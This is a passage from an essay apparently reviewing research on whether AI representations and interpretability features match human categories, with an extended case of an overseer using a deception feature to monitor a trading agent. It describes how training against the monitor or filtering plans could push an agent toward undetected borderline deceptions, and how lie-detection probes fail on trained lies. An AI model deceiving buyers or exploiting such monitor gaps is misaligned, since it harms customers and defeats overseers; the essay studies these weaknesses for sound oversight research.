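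The part about distances is convincing, although the strictest settings would count even small differences as disagreement. The claim about global structure is weaker, as Shi and colleagues explained in October. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping a longer link for that one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the tree is mostly another way of measuring nearest neighbours. The remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would predict in at least 93% of pairs, but it is unclear whether their number increases with model size.

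Shi and colleagues also repeated the test with larger collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Their results make it possible to estimate how much agreement on ten neighbours falls each time the collection doubles.

| Models compared | Typical change in agreement per doubling |
|---|---|
| The same language model trained from different seeds | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
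| Unrelated models | −50% |

They attribute the collapse in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a large collection than in a small one. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, since Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection precisely to test a finer scale. Both papers imply that an agreement score is meaningless without the number of neighbours and the size of the collection. The table also shows that vision and language models lose agreement more slowly than unrelated models would, but faster than models of the same kind.

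Shi and colleagues' most surprising finding is about the correction itself, which can make a real increase look like a decrease. Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one, and the chance level for those layers is 0.10 in both models. Corrected for that level, the scores rise from 0.44 to 0.50. But after a shuffle, the highest score comes from whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these may be different layers. If the correction uses their chance level instead, say 0.30 for the small model and 0.45 for the large one, the corrected scores fall from 0.29 to 0.18.

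Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 models, where the average correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. That seems fair, but their evidence is also fragile. The LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes. Correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best also reversed the trend, which they had not expected. In another family, preparing the activations differently turned the trends for both CKA and nearest neighbours from clearly positive to almost perfectly negative.

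The trends with model size are therefore poor evidence for any of the hypotheses about convergence. The evidence for the agreement itself is stronger, because vision and language models place broadly similar things together far more often than chance would predict, and this finding held after every correction these researchers tried.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can use untrained models as a baseline, as well as random pairings of inputs. Two untrained networks that read the same captions would probably agree well beyond chance, because captions with many words in common produce similar activations in both. Shuffling the captions wouldn't reveal that this agreement comes from the captions rather than from training. Pictures and captions share no words or pixels, so even coarse agreement between vision and language models is more informative than a higher score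 between two language models.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The features got similar automatic scores for interpretability whether the transformers had been trained on text or had random weights. This is likely because random weights still keep different words apart. In an untrained network, a feature that activates whenever the word "Tuesday" appears will get a clear and accurate label, although the network has learned nothing about the days of the week.

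*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used real language models and made the SAE partly random instead. In one version, each feature's direction for rebuilding the activations started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's own features, this version should do much worse on them than a normal SAE.

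| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A label's accuracy is how often a language model given only the label correctly predicted whether the feature would be active on a passage. Half of the 100 test passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The partly random SAE produced features with sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

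However, "partly random" directions leave more room for learning than the phrase suggests. A direction made of 0.8 parts of its random starting point and 0.6 parts of any direction at right angles to it satisfies the rule, so training can give a feature a cosine of up to about 0.6 with a direction that suits the data. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the random directions completely, the SAE explained just 58% of the variation. When they instead froze the part that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7. Learning evidently contributes to the results, but the standard scores can't distinguish an SAE that was free to find the right directions from one that had to stay near its random starting directions.

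The researchers also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. They made some features much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common. If real models are similar, an SAE could summarize a model's activations well and still miss the rare features that an overseer may care most about.

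Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature's recurrence across many SAEs does distinguish trained networks from random ones, which makes recurrence better evidence of learning than a good label.

The size of a dictionary creates a further problem, much like that of choosing the best pair of layers. Suppose the overseer searches 73,728 features, the number in Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B, for the one that best separates ten deceptive texts from ten honest ones. If a coin toss decided whether each feature was active on each text, more than 400 features would still classify at least 16 of the 20 texts correctly. With 100 texts, she could expect none to classify at least 80 correctly. Real features are active on far fewer texts than a coin toss would suggest,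 so she should measure the baseline for her own dictionary. She can do this by shuffling the "deceptive" and "honest" labels among the texts, searching for the best feature again, and repeating the process a few hundred times.

A feature for concealment would pass this test easily, because deceptive texts usually involve hiding something and honest ones usually don't. As with colour words, she needs a baseline that preserves this obvious pattern. She could collect only texts in which someone withholds information, including many honest ones, such as those about clinics keeping patients' records private, and shuffle the marks among them. If her feature responds only to concealment, it should do about as well with the shuffled marks as with the real ones.

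## Do the boundaries match, and whose categories are the standard?

A feature can beat every chance baseline and still have different boundaries from the human category it is named after. Category boundaries also differ between human languages. In *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Barbara Malt and colleagues compared how speakers of different languages judge and name everyday containers. The speakers largely agreed on which containers were similar, but their languages grouped the containers under names differently. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to infer people's similarity judgements from their words.

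Speakers of two languages can agree on how similar objects are but draw word boundaries in different places. In an invented example, six containers range from a very narrow neck (1) to a very wide mouth (6). Speakers of both languages agree exactly on how similar any two containers are, but the word for "bottle" covers containers 1 to 3 in one language and 1 to 5 in the other.

| What a researcher compares | Result |
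|---|---|
| Order of all the similarities (RSA) | 1, a perfect match |
| Best example of a bottle | Container 1 in both languages |
| Containers that both languages classify alike | 4 of 6 |
| Overlap of the two extensions | 3 of 5, or 0.6 |

This is a problem for the larger comparisons between language models and people, because they mostly measure similarity. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models that anyone can download on 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The human data were odd-one-out judgements that earlier researchers had collected online from 12,340 people. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects, then shifted, rotated and rescaled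 it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Each model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its fitted map explained.

Models trained to follow instructions scored higher, and this training predicted the score better than size did. Results on standard tests predicted the score only imperfectly. GPT-5.4 did worse than some open models with much lower test results, while fastText, a far simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well.

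The models were closest to people on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and further away on words with several meanings. A test of typical examples will therefore overstate how closely they match people. The models also scored higher on groups such as furniture and containers than on animals and food. But Malt's speakers judged containers similarly and named them differently, so a high score on containers is very weak evidence of where a model would stop using the word "bottle".

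### Colours away from the best examples

Colour naming allows a more direct test of boundaries. The best examples of colour words cluster across the 110 languages of the World Color Survey, while the boundaries vary. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) showed Berlin and Kay's chips to models that take both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word name. It reports accuracy of 94–98% on 111 typical, strongly coloured chips and 70–83% on the full set of 330. Its complete results for six models vary more, from 83% to 100% on the typical chips and from 64% to 83% on the full set.

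The two sets of chips had different standards. For the 111 typical chips, the standard was the names that people had given, while for the full set it was the output of two computer models of human colour naming, NICE and Benavente. Some of the "errors" on the full set may therefore be mistakes by NICE or Benavente, so the comparison does not reliably measure how much worse the AI models get near the boundaries.

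If we assume that NICE names the typical chips as people do, we can still roughly estimate its accuracy on the other 219 chips as $(330a - 111b)/219$, where $a$ is the accuracy on all 330 chips and $b$ is the accuracy on the 111.

| Model | 111 typical chips, against people | All 330 chips, against NICE | Estimate for the other 219 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 98% | 82% | 73% |
| JanusPro | 98% | 81% | 72% |
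| GLM4.1V | 100% | 78% | 66% |
| InternVL2.5 | 94% | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83% | 65% | 56% |
| MiniCPM V4.5 | 88% | 64% | 52% |

If NICE gets some typical chips wrong, the scores in the last column are too low. The ranking of the models is safer evidence, since all the models in each column were scored against the same standard. GLM4.1V named all 111 typical chips, which lie near the category centres, as people do. But it came third on the full set, which includes chips further out, whichever computer model was used as the standard.

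People have trouble with such colours too. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in their own words, mostly in Russian but also in English and Kazakh. For highly saturated shades, 74% of the names matched the hue on the researchers' list, compared with 25% for weakly saturated shades. These scores are only a rough measure of how much people agree, because if all 92 had called a dull yellow "beige", they would have scored zero. But their names for the yellows did vary, and included brown, grey, mustard, beige and others.

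A model that scores 60% on the less typical chips might therefore do no worse than a person. To find out, researchers would need to have several people name each of the 219 chips, then score each person against the others the same way they score the model.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also let the models answer freely, 100 times for each of 957 colours. The models had 21 terms in common, which made up about two-thirds of their answers. But GLM4.1V called a wide range of colours "blue", while Qwen 2.5 divided that range into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". We can't tell whether the models differ in which colours they count as blue or only in how specific their answers are. Asking them "Is this a kind of blue?" would settle it.

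### A board game with 480 colours

In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, August 2026), researchers in Valencia did build human disagreement into their standard. They used the 480 colours of a board game and analysed the answers of 316 people, who each chose the best colour for 15 of 100 words, such as "banana" and "rage". They also tested 162 models that score how well a picture matches a text, taking each model's highest-scoring colour as its guess.

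A guess $x$ counted as human-like if it fell within the region that should contain about 95% of people's answers. The distance

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

had to be below about 2.45, where $\mu$ is the average human answer and $\Sigma$ describes how widely, and in which directions, the answers spread. The researchers then put each person through the same test, using everybody else's answers as the standard. The table gives failure rates for people and for two of the six families of models.

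| Words | People | OpenAI-type models (94) | MobileCLIP models (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Animals | 16% | 21% | 9% |
| Plants | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Minerals | 15% | 13% | 4% |
| Environment | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Subjective ideas | 19% | 26% | 13% |
| Popular culture | 20% | 29% | 21% |

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues seem to oversimplify when they conclude that models match people on concrete things and diverge on abstract or cultural ones. The OpenAI-type models did worst on words about the environment, and MobileCLIP models failed less often than people on subjective ideas. The models also did badly on some very concrete words. People mostly chose red for "apple", while the models' most frequent choice was a greyish blue. More than a quarter of the models also defaulted to that colour when given meaningless input.

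Failing less often than people doesn't make a model more human than people. A model that always gave the average human answer would never fail, although hardly anybody answers like that. The average can even be a colour that nobody chose. People were split between blue and yellow for "submarine", and the average of those is probably near grey, so a model that knew nothing about submarines and fell back on greyish blue might pass.

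In a second test, the researchers compared the average of a model's five best colours with the average human answer. Failure rates rose to between 21% and 71%, depending on the family and the kind of word. The researchers take this to mean that models miss people's secondary associations, such as a less obvious colour for a familiar object. But the second test is also much stricter. If 30 people answered, and the model's five colours were as spread out as theirs, the model's average could be only about half as far from the human average as a single guess and still pass. The human failure rates come from the single-guess test, so they can't be the baseline for the second.

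The participants were mostly young Spanish speakers, and most of the Spanish speakers chose yellow for "tractor". Real tractors are often green or red, but a popular Spanish song is about a yellow one, so a model that answered "green" could lose a point because of the song.

### Which humans?

The choice of language affects even how much models agree with each other. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked their question in ten languages, the models shared 22 colour terms in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 6 to 13 in most of the others. The most frequent answer was "green" in seven of the languages and "blue" in Russian and Korean. The researchers attribute the gaps in vocabulary mainly to training data, because the number of shared terms differed widely even between closely related languages such as Spanish (13) and Italian (6 or 7).

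To judge whether a model is unusually far from English speakers, we need to know how far other people are from them. The largest studies of this question use *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the contexts it occurs in. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages this way. They took a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and looked up their translations in another. Then they checked whether the neighbours closest to the word in the first language were also closest in the second, and repeated this in the opposite direction.

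For example, the nearest neighbours of English *beautiful* are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.51 to 0.55, measured as correlations where 1 is a perfect match. The French translations of these neighbours are much less similar to *beau*, at 0.20 to 0.32.

| Meaning | Average score between languages |
|---|---|
| Best-matched numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49–0.84 |
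| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Branch, feather | 0.12 |

These scores look worse than they are, because even comparing English with English, using two different collections of text, gave an average of only 0.53. The order of the meanings is more informative, and it counts against the view that categories simply reflect the world. On that view, words for branches and feathers, which are the same everywhere, should match better than words for weeks and numbers, which people invented. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a meaning is and how well it matches. They suggest that numbers and kinship terms match well because a few strict relations, such as generation and sex, organise the whole group. Words also matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures, even after the researchers controlled for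 geography and shared history.

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reached a different result on concreteness. They found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones across 35 languages. They attribute the difference to their sample of about 10,000 words from all areas of meaning, and to their method, which compared every word with every other and not just with its 100 nearest neighbours. If they are right, the two studies may have measured different things. The meaning "branch", for example, could have a similar place among all meanings in every language while its nearest neighbours differ.

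Their main finding is that relations within a group of meanings vary less across languages than relations between groups. Words for music, for example, have similar relations to one another in different languages, but music may be close to religion in one language and not in another. The same pattern appeared in 38,500 English essays by learners from the 35 language backgrounds, which is a useful check because it required no translation.

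This is discouraging for the overseer with a deception feature, although it applies to her case only by analogy. Lies and frauds belong together in any language. Her difficult cases are those where deception borders on something else, such as medical confidentiality, politeness or salesmanship. If languages differ most in how such groups relate to one another, the easy cases will make human categories look more uniform than they are.

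The size of the differences also depends on what researchers compare. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues measured the same 53 languages in several ways. When they described each word by its nearest neighbours, the typical correlation between two languages was about 0.3. When they described each word by its closeness to 13 basic dimensions, such as colour, taste, number and emotion, the correlation was nearly 0.6. Someone could therefore strengthen the case that people are alike, or that they differ, by choosing the measure that favours it.

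### People measured through a model

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to 81 languages and 196 basic concepts. They fed single words from online vocabulary lists into two multilingual language models, mBERT and XLM-R, and used RSA to compare the activations across languages. In both models, correlations were higher for "socio-cultural" meanings than for meanings about nature and motion. The socio-cultural group consists of things like numerals, colours, times and properties, so the result doesn't show that concepts like deception match across languages.

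The overall correlations were tiny, about 0.09 with mBERT and 0.07 with XLM-R. They were well above what shuffled concepts would produce, but it is hard to believe that speakers of different languages agree so little about which basic concepts are similar. The models probably add a lot of noise, but we can't tell how much without something like the English-with-English comparison.

The numbers also seem to reflect the models as well as the speakers. Wang and colleagues had to drop Javanese because mBERT gave identical activations for more than half of its words. That was clearly a fault in the model rather than a fact about Javanese speakers, but a milder fault could be mistaken for a real difference between languages.

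Spelling creates the opposite error. As an example of how related languages resemble each other, the researchers note that Dutch matches Afrikaans better than it matches Basque on words including *who*, *when*, *how* and *what*. In both languages, Dutch and Afrikaans, those words are *wie*, *wanneer*, *hoe* and *wat*. The model's input is only the letters, which are the same for both languages, so it has to produce the same activations. The match would be just as good if Dutch and Afrikaans speakers used the words quite differently.

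A study like this can't serve as an independent human standard, because no people took part in it. If the overseer found that her model matched mBERT's picture of French speakers, she would have found agreement between two models, which may well have learned from the same French web pages and share the same mistakes. If they didn't match, she wouldn't know which model was wrong about French speakers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to compare their results with speakers' own judgements, and they predict that people will show the same contrast between the two groups of meanings.

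Embeddings carry some information about people. One piece of evidence is the good result in the 77-model comparison for fastText, which Thompson and colleagues used for their main analysis. But their scores had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch and English translations are, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Fu and colleagues collected ratings from 253 speakers of eight languages. Ratings like these are slower to gather than embeddings, but researchers could use them to show that a model is wrong about people.

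### Human variation as a scale

If somebody did collect the judgements directly, an attractive way to score a model would be to ask whether it differs from English speakers more than other people do. Requiring it to agree with English speakers on every case would be unreasonable, since English speakers don't agree with each other and people elsewhere differ from them without being any less human.

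To make this precise, let $d(A,B)$ be the share of test cases that groups $A$ and $B$ classify differently, going by the majority in each group. $M$ is the model, $E$ and $E'$ are two separate groups of English speakers, and $\bar d(L,E)$ is the average difference between English speakers and other language communities. The score is

$$s = \frac{d(M,E) - d(E,E')}{\bar d(L,E) - d(E,E')}.$$

A model with $s = 0$ differs from English speakers only as much as a second group of English speakers would, and a model with $s = 1$ differs from them as much as a typical community with another language. If the two groups of English speakers disagree on 4 of 100 cases, and a typical community with another language disagrees with English speakers on 20, then a model that disagrees with English speakers on 12 has $s = 0.5$.

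The scale is useful because it corrects for cases that are hard for everybody and doesn't treat English as the only human way to sort things. But the other languages would have to be reasonably independent of each other, or the average would mostly describe one language family.

But a count of disagreements leaves out what they are about. In an invented set of 100 cases, a model and a community each differ from English speakers on 20.

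| Cases | English speakers | Another community | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 insincere compliments | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |
| 20 people who mislead with true statements | Deception | Deception | Not deception |
| 60 clear cases | – | Same as English speakers | Same as English speakers |

If this community is typical, the model gets $s = 1$. Yet the model and the community disagree with each other on 40 cases, while each disagrees with English speakers on 20. The model differs from English as much as a human language does, but not in the way that any human language in the comparison does. Carlsson and colleagues similarly found that many of their efficient artificial colour vocabularies were unlike any in the World Color Survey. A second score, the model's distance from the closest human community, would show this difference.

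It wouldn't help the overseer, though. A feature could have exactly the same extension as the Yucatec verb *óok*, putting it at zero distance from the closest human community, and the overseer could still misread it. Suppose an English-speaking researcher labels the feature "enter" because the texts on which it is most active describe people walking through doors. When the feature becomes active, an English-speaking overseer will think that something has moved. A Yucatec speaker who knew the feature as *óok* would remember that somebody might just have put a toy house over a bee.

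People who speak different languages have the same problem, but they can reduce it. In the essays that Lewis and colleagues studied, weaker writers showed more of their native language's associations than stronger writers did, which suggests that learners gradually move towards the way English speakers use the words. A listener can also ask what a speaker meant. A feature doesn't change to fit how someone reads its label, and the reader can't ask it for clarification.

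Variation between languages is therefore a fair standard for calling a model's categories human-like, but not for deciding whether a particular person can rely on a label. That decision has to be based on the categories of the people who will read the label, or on the rule they are enforcing. A bank that monitors a model for fraud needs the legal category, and its customers' everyday sense of "deception" could be a poor substitute.

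The overseer can still use the variation to choose her test cases. Cases that language communities disagree about are likely to be near a boundary, and she may not have thought of them herself. If speakers of several languages judged a few hundred situations, she could give the disputed ones to her own reviewers and compare their answers with the feature. If her reviewers disagreed with each other about insincere compliments or the fund manager, no feature could match them all, and they would have to decide what the alarm is for before anyone could test it.

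## How close must the match be for oversight?

Suppose the reviewers have settled what counts as deception, and the overseer uses her feature to watch an AI agent that buys and sells goods for a company. In this invented example, the agent takes 10,000 actions, and the reviewers would call 100 of them deceptive. Eighty of these are typical, such as hiding a fault from a buyer. The other 20 are borderline, such as misleading a buyer with carefully chosen true statements.

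| Kind of action | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical deception | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| Borderline deception | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 50 | 9,850 |

The feature agrees with the reviewers on 9,933 actions, or 99.3%, but a detector that never flagged anything would agree with them on 99%. Correcting for chance, as error consistency does, lowers the score to 0.71. The feature catches 99% of the typical deceptions but only 20% of the borderline ones, an important difference that neither score shows.

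Spot checks probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Only 17 of the 9,867 unflagged actions are deceptive, so reviewers who checked 500 of them at random would find no deception about two times in five.

Adding the similar features from the other four models may not help either. If each of those features also caught a fifth of the borderline deceptions, independently of the others, together they would catch about 9 of the 16 that the first one missed. But if all five features have the same boundary, the other four would catch none of the 16, and the five would agree on all 10,000 actions, which would look reassuring. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so the overseer can't assume the features are independent.

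Whether the 16 matter depends on what she wants the feature for. If her reviewers only have time to read a few hundred actions, the feature gives them 133, of which 83 are deceptive, which is far better than reading at random. But the feature is a poor safeguard if a single borderline deception could ruin an investor.

### When something searches for the gap

Now suppose the developer trains the agent to make money and penalizes every action that the feature flags. The developer hopes this will make the agent honest, but unflagged deceptions still make money, so training may instead push the agent towards those. If it ends up with 100 deceptions that all resemble the ones the feature missed, the feature catches none of them. Its agreement with the reviewers falls only from 99.3% to 98.5%, because 50 false alarms and 100 misses are only 150 errors in 10,000 actions.

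This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the feature and isn't being trained. If the agent drafts twenty plans for each deal and a filter removes the flagged ones, any deceptive plans that remain are ones the filter can't detect. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in image recognition, where an attacker can often make a classifier mistake a dog for a car by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes this to the difference between agreeing with people on most pictures and agreeing on all of them. Ordinary tests measure how often a classifier agrees with people, so it can score well and still get wrong the exceptions that an attacker looks for.

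"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" tried to narrow the gap between human and machine vision by imitating the human eye, which moves constantly and sees most of a scene blurred. Its classifier received each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise and small shifts. It also combined predictions from several layers of the network, because an attack on the final layer left most earlier layers still classifying the original object correctly. Without any training on pictures altered to fool it, the classifier reached about 72% accuracy on such pictures from CIFAR-10 and about 48% on those from the harder CIFAR-100. The changes needed to fool it also made more sense to people. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features.

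Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if attacks on a model look meaningful to people, the model will be hard to attack. Their own model was a counterexample. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used attacks adapted to this defence, and accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (The original 72% came from combining several trained copies.) Zhang and colleagues still think the method is useful for visualizing what a classifier has learned. But if an overseer optimized a text to activate her feature and the result read like a confession of fraud, that would not show that the feature's boundary is right.

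### Pictures made to divide two classifiers

Even a classifier that withstands tiny changes can have the wrong boundaries. The usual training for robustness teaches it to give the same answer to a picture and slightly altered copies of it, but provides no direct guidance about pictures that are further from anything in the training set.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested classifiers on such pictures. They took four classifiers that were among the best at resisting attacks, and generated pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. To make one picture, they chose two classifiers and gave each a different target, for example "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. A network called BigGAN turned a list of numbers into a picture $x$, and a search program kept adjusting the numbers to reduce

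$$L = -\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x),$$

where $p_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to its target $A$, and $p_2(B \mid x)$ is the same for the second classifier and its target $B$. $L$ is close to zero only when both classifiers are nearly certain of their different answers. Using BigGAN kept the pictures from turning into meaningless noise, so they all contained something that looked like an object.

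The researchers used eight classes and every pair of classifiers, and kept 1,008 pictures. Ten people chose between the two targets for each picture.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A classifier with people, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same, on pictures that all ten people classified alike | 45.3–54.5% |
| A classifier with people, on pictures made to divide two others | 64.6–72.0% |
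| 17 further robust classifiers with people, on average | 67.3% |
| One person with another, on average | 81.3% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence against a match than they look. On every picture, the two classifiers give different answers and people choose one of those answers, so exactly one classifier agrees with them. The classifiers' average therefore has to be 50%, even if people are unanimous. But one of the four classifiers could have been much closer to people than the rest, and none stood out. In simulations, a classifier that judged the pictures as people do scored 85.5–87.9%.

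The later rows are better evidence of a general mismatch, because nobody had designed the pictures to fool those classifiers. Among the 17 further classifiers, those that resisted attacks better did not tend to agree more with people. The pictures are very unusual, though, so these percentages don't measure how often the classifiers would disagree with people about ordinary photographs.

An overseer could borrow the method by searching for texts on which two models' deception features disagree, then asking her reviewers to judge them. Every such text would expose an error in at least one feature. But the search would not find the 16 borderline deceptions if all five features miss them, because the features would then agree. To find those, she needs people who can think of such cases or already know of some.

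### Does the model use the feature?

A feature can warn an overseer reliably without influencing what the model does, as a thermometer can reveal a fever without causing it. But if the model's decisions depend on something else that tends to accompany the feature, further training could make one appear without the other. The overseer therefore has reason to ask whether the model uses the feature.

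In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested how much information models share about whether they will answer a problem correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict this from one model's activations, then tried the probe on other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models seem to share some of this information, but not much.

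They then removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On problems that all 14 of their main models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only five such problems, so even with all 14 models this would be about one changed answer in 70. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed on average, ranging from 3% to 7% between models. Usama and Chang conclude that models share this information but hardly use it.

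Another possibility is that the models store the information more than once. Suppose a model has two copies of a fact and acts on it if either copy is active. Removing one copy wouldn't change the model's behavior, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact. There is some evidence that deception is stored this way. *Beyond Liars' Bench* repeatedly trained a classifier to recognize lies and removed the direction it had used. On one set of lies, this procedure scored 0.82 at telling lies from honest answers and an ordinary probe scored 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the information is partly spread out. Usama and Chang acknowledge that their method would miss information that isn't stored linearly.

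The outcome they measured may also be the wrong one. A student who suspects her answer is wrong may still write it down because she has nothing better. Without that suspicion, she would give the same answer but might sound more confident. Similarly, a model could use information about its own correctness to decide how cautiously to phrase an answer, and a count of changed answers wouldn't detect this.

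Large effects can be misleading too. Usama and Chang switched off single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and changed up to 63% of one model's answers. They point out that switching off a head disrupts the model in general, so the changed answers don't show that the head carried information about correctness.

If the overseer removes her deception feature to find out what the model uses it for, she should then train a new probe to check that the information is gone. She should also compare any change in the model's behaviour with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

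Usama and Chang also found that models resemble each other much more in the layers before a decision forms than in those after it, with CKA scores of 0.875 and 0.274. The first score is hard to interpret because untrained models reached 0.864 in a separate comparison. Still, the large drop suggests that a feature found in five models is more likely to concern what a text is about than what the model will do. For example, a feature that responds to deception in a crime novel could concern the novel's content.

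### Old lies and new ones

Several groups have tested monitors on cases unlike those they were trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained a probe on direct factual lies and tested it on four other kinds of lies. The table gives the share of lies the probe caught and its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer.

| What the model lied about | Lies caught | AUROC | AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of lie |
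|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | 99% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 10% | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 76% | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it had hazardous knowledge | 0% | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The 76% in the third row is not a success, because honest answers tended to score even higher than the lies. In the last row, the probe was almost perfectly backwards. Yet the final column shows that the models' activations contained information that separates these lies from honest answers. The probes in that column had an advantage because they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Still, the main problem seems to be that a boundary learned from one kind of lie was wrong for the others.

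Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *Did you lie?*. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words without believing anything. They reviewed the models that researchers commonly use to test lie detectors and found limited evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said.

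They therefore trained 13 models with secrets and looked for signs of the hidden beliefs. One model secretly believed that the user was female and denied it when asked. When the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form *allée* for "went", so the belief affected more than the answers the model was trained to give.

Cooney and colleagues compared how well detectors did on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

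| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

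The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set its cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary text, and part of the failure came from this cut-off being in the wrong place for the new lies. Somebody with examples of the new lies could easily move the cut-off, but an overseer is unlikely to have such examples.

Training was only part of the cause of the decline. The first probe also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same secretive behaviour about gender, so it had trouble with that kind of lie anyway. The second probe scored 0.85 on the prompted behaviour, which suggests that training caused its decline. None of these models had learned to avoid the detectors, so deliberately optimizing a model to do so could make the results worse.

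### How sure silence can make her

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, even if it responds to something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

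The strong hope makes it possible to put a number on how close the match has to be. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal, and her feature stays silent. In the example of the trading agent, the feature missed 17% of deceptions and passed 99.5% of honest actions. If those rates apply, the probability that the model is lying falls to

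$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.17}{0.2 \times 0.17 + 0.8 \times 0.995} \approx 0.04.$$

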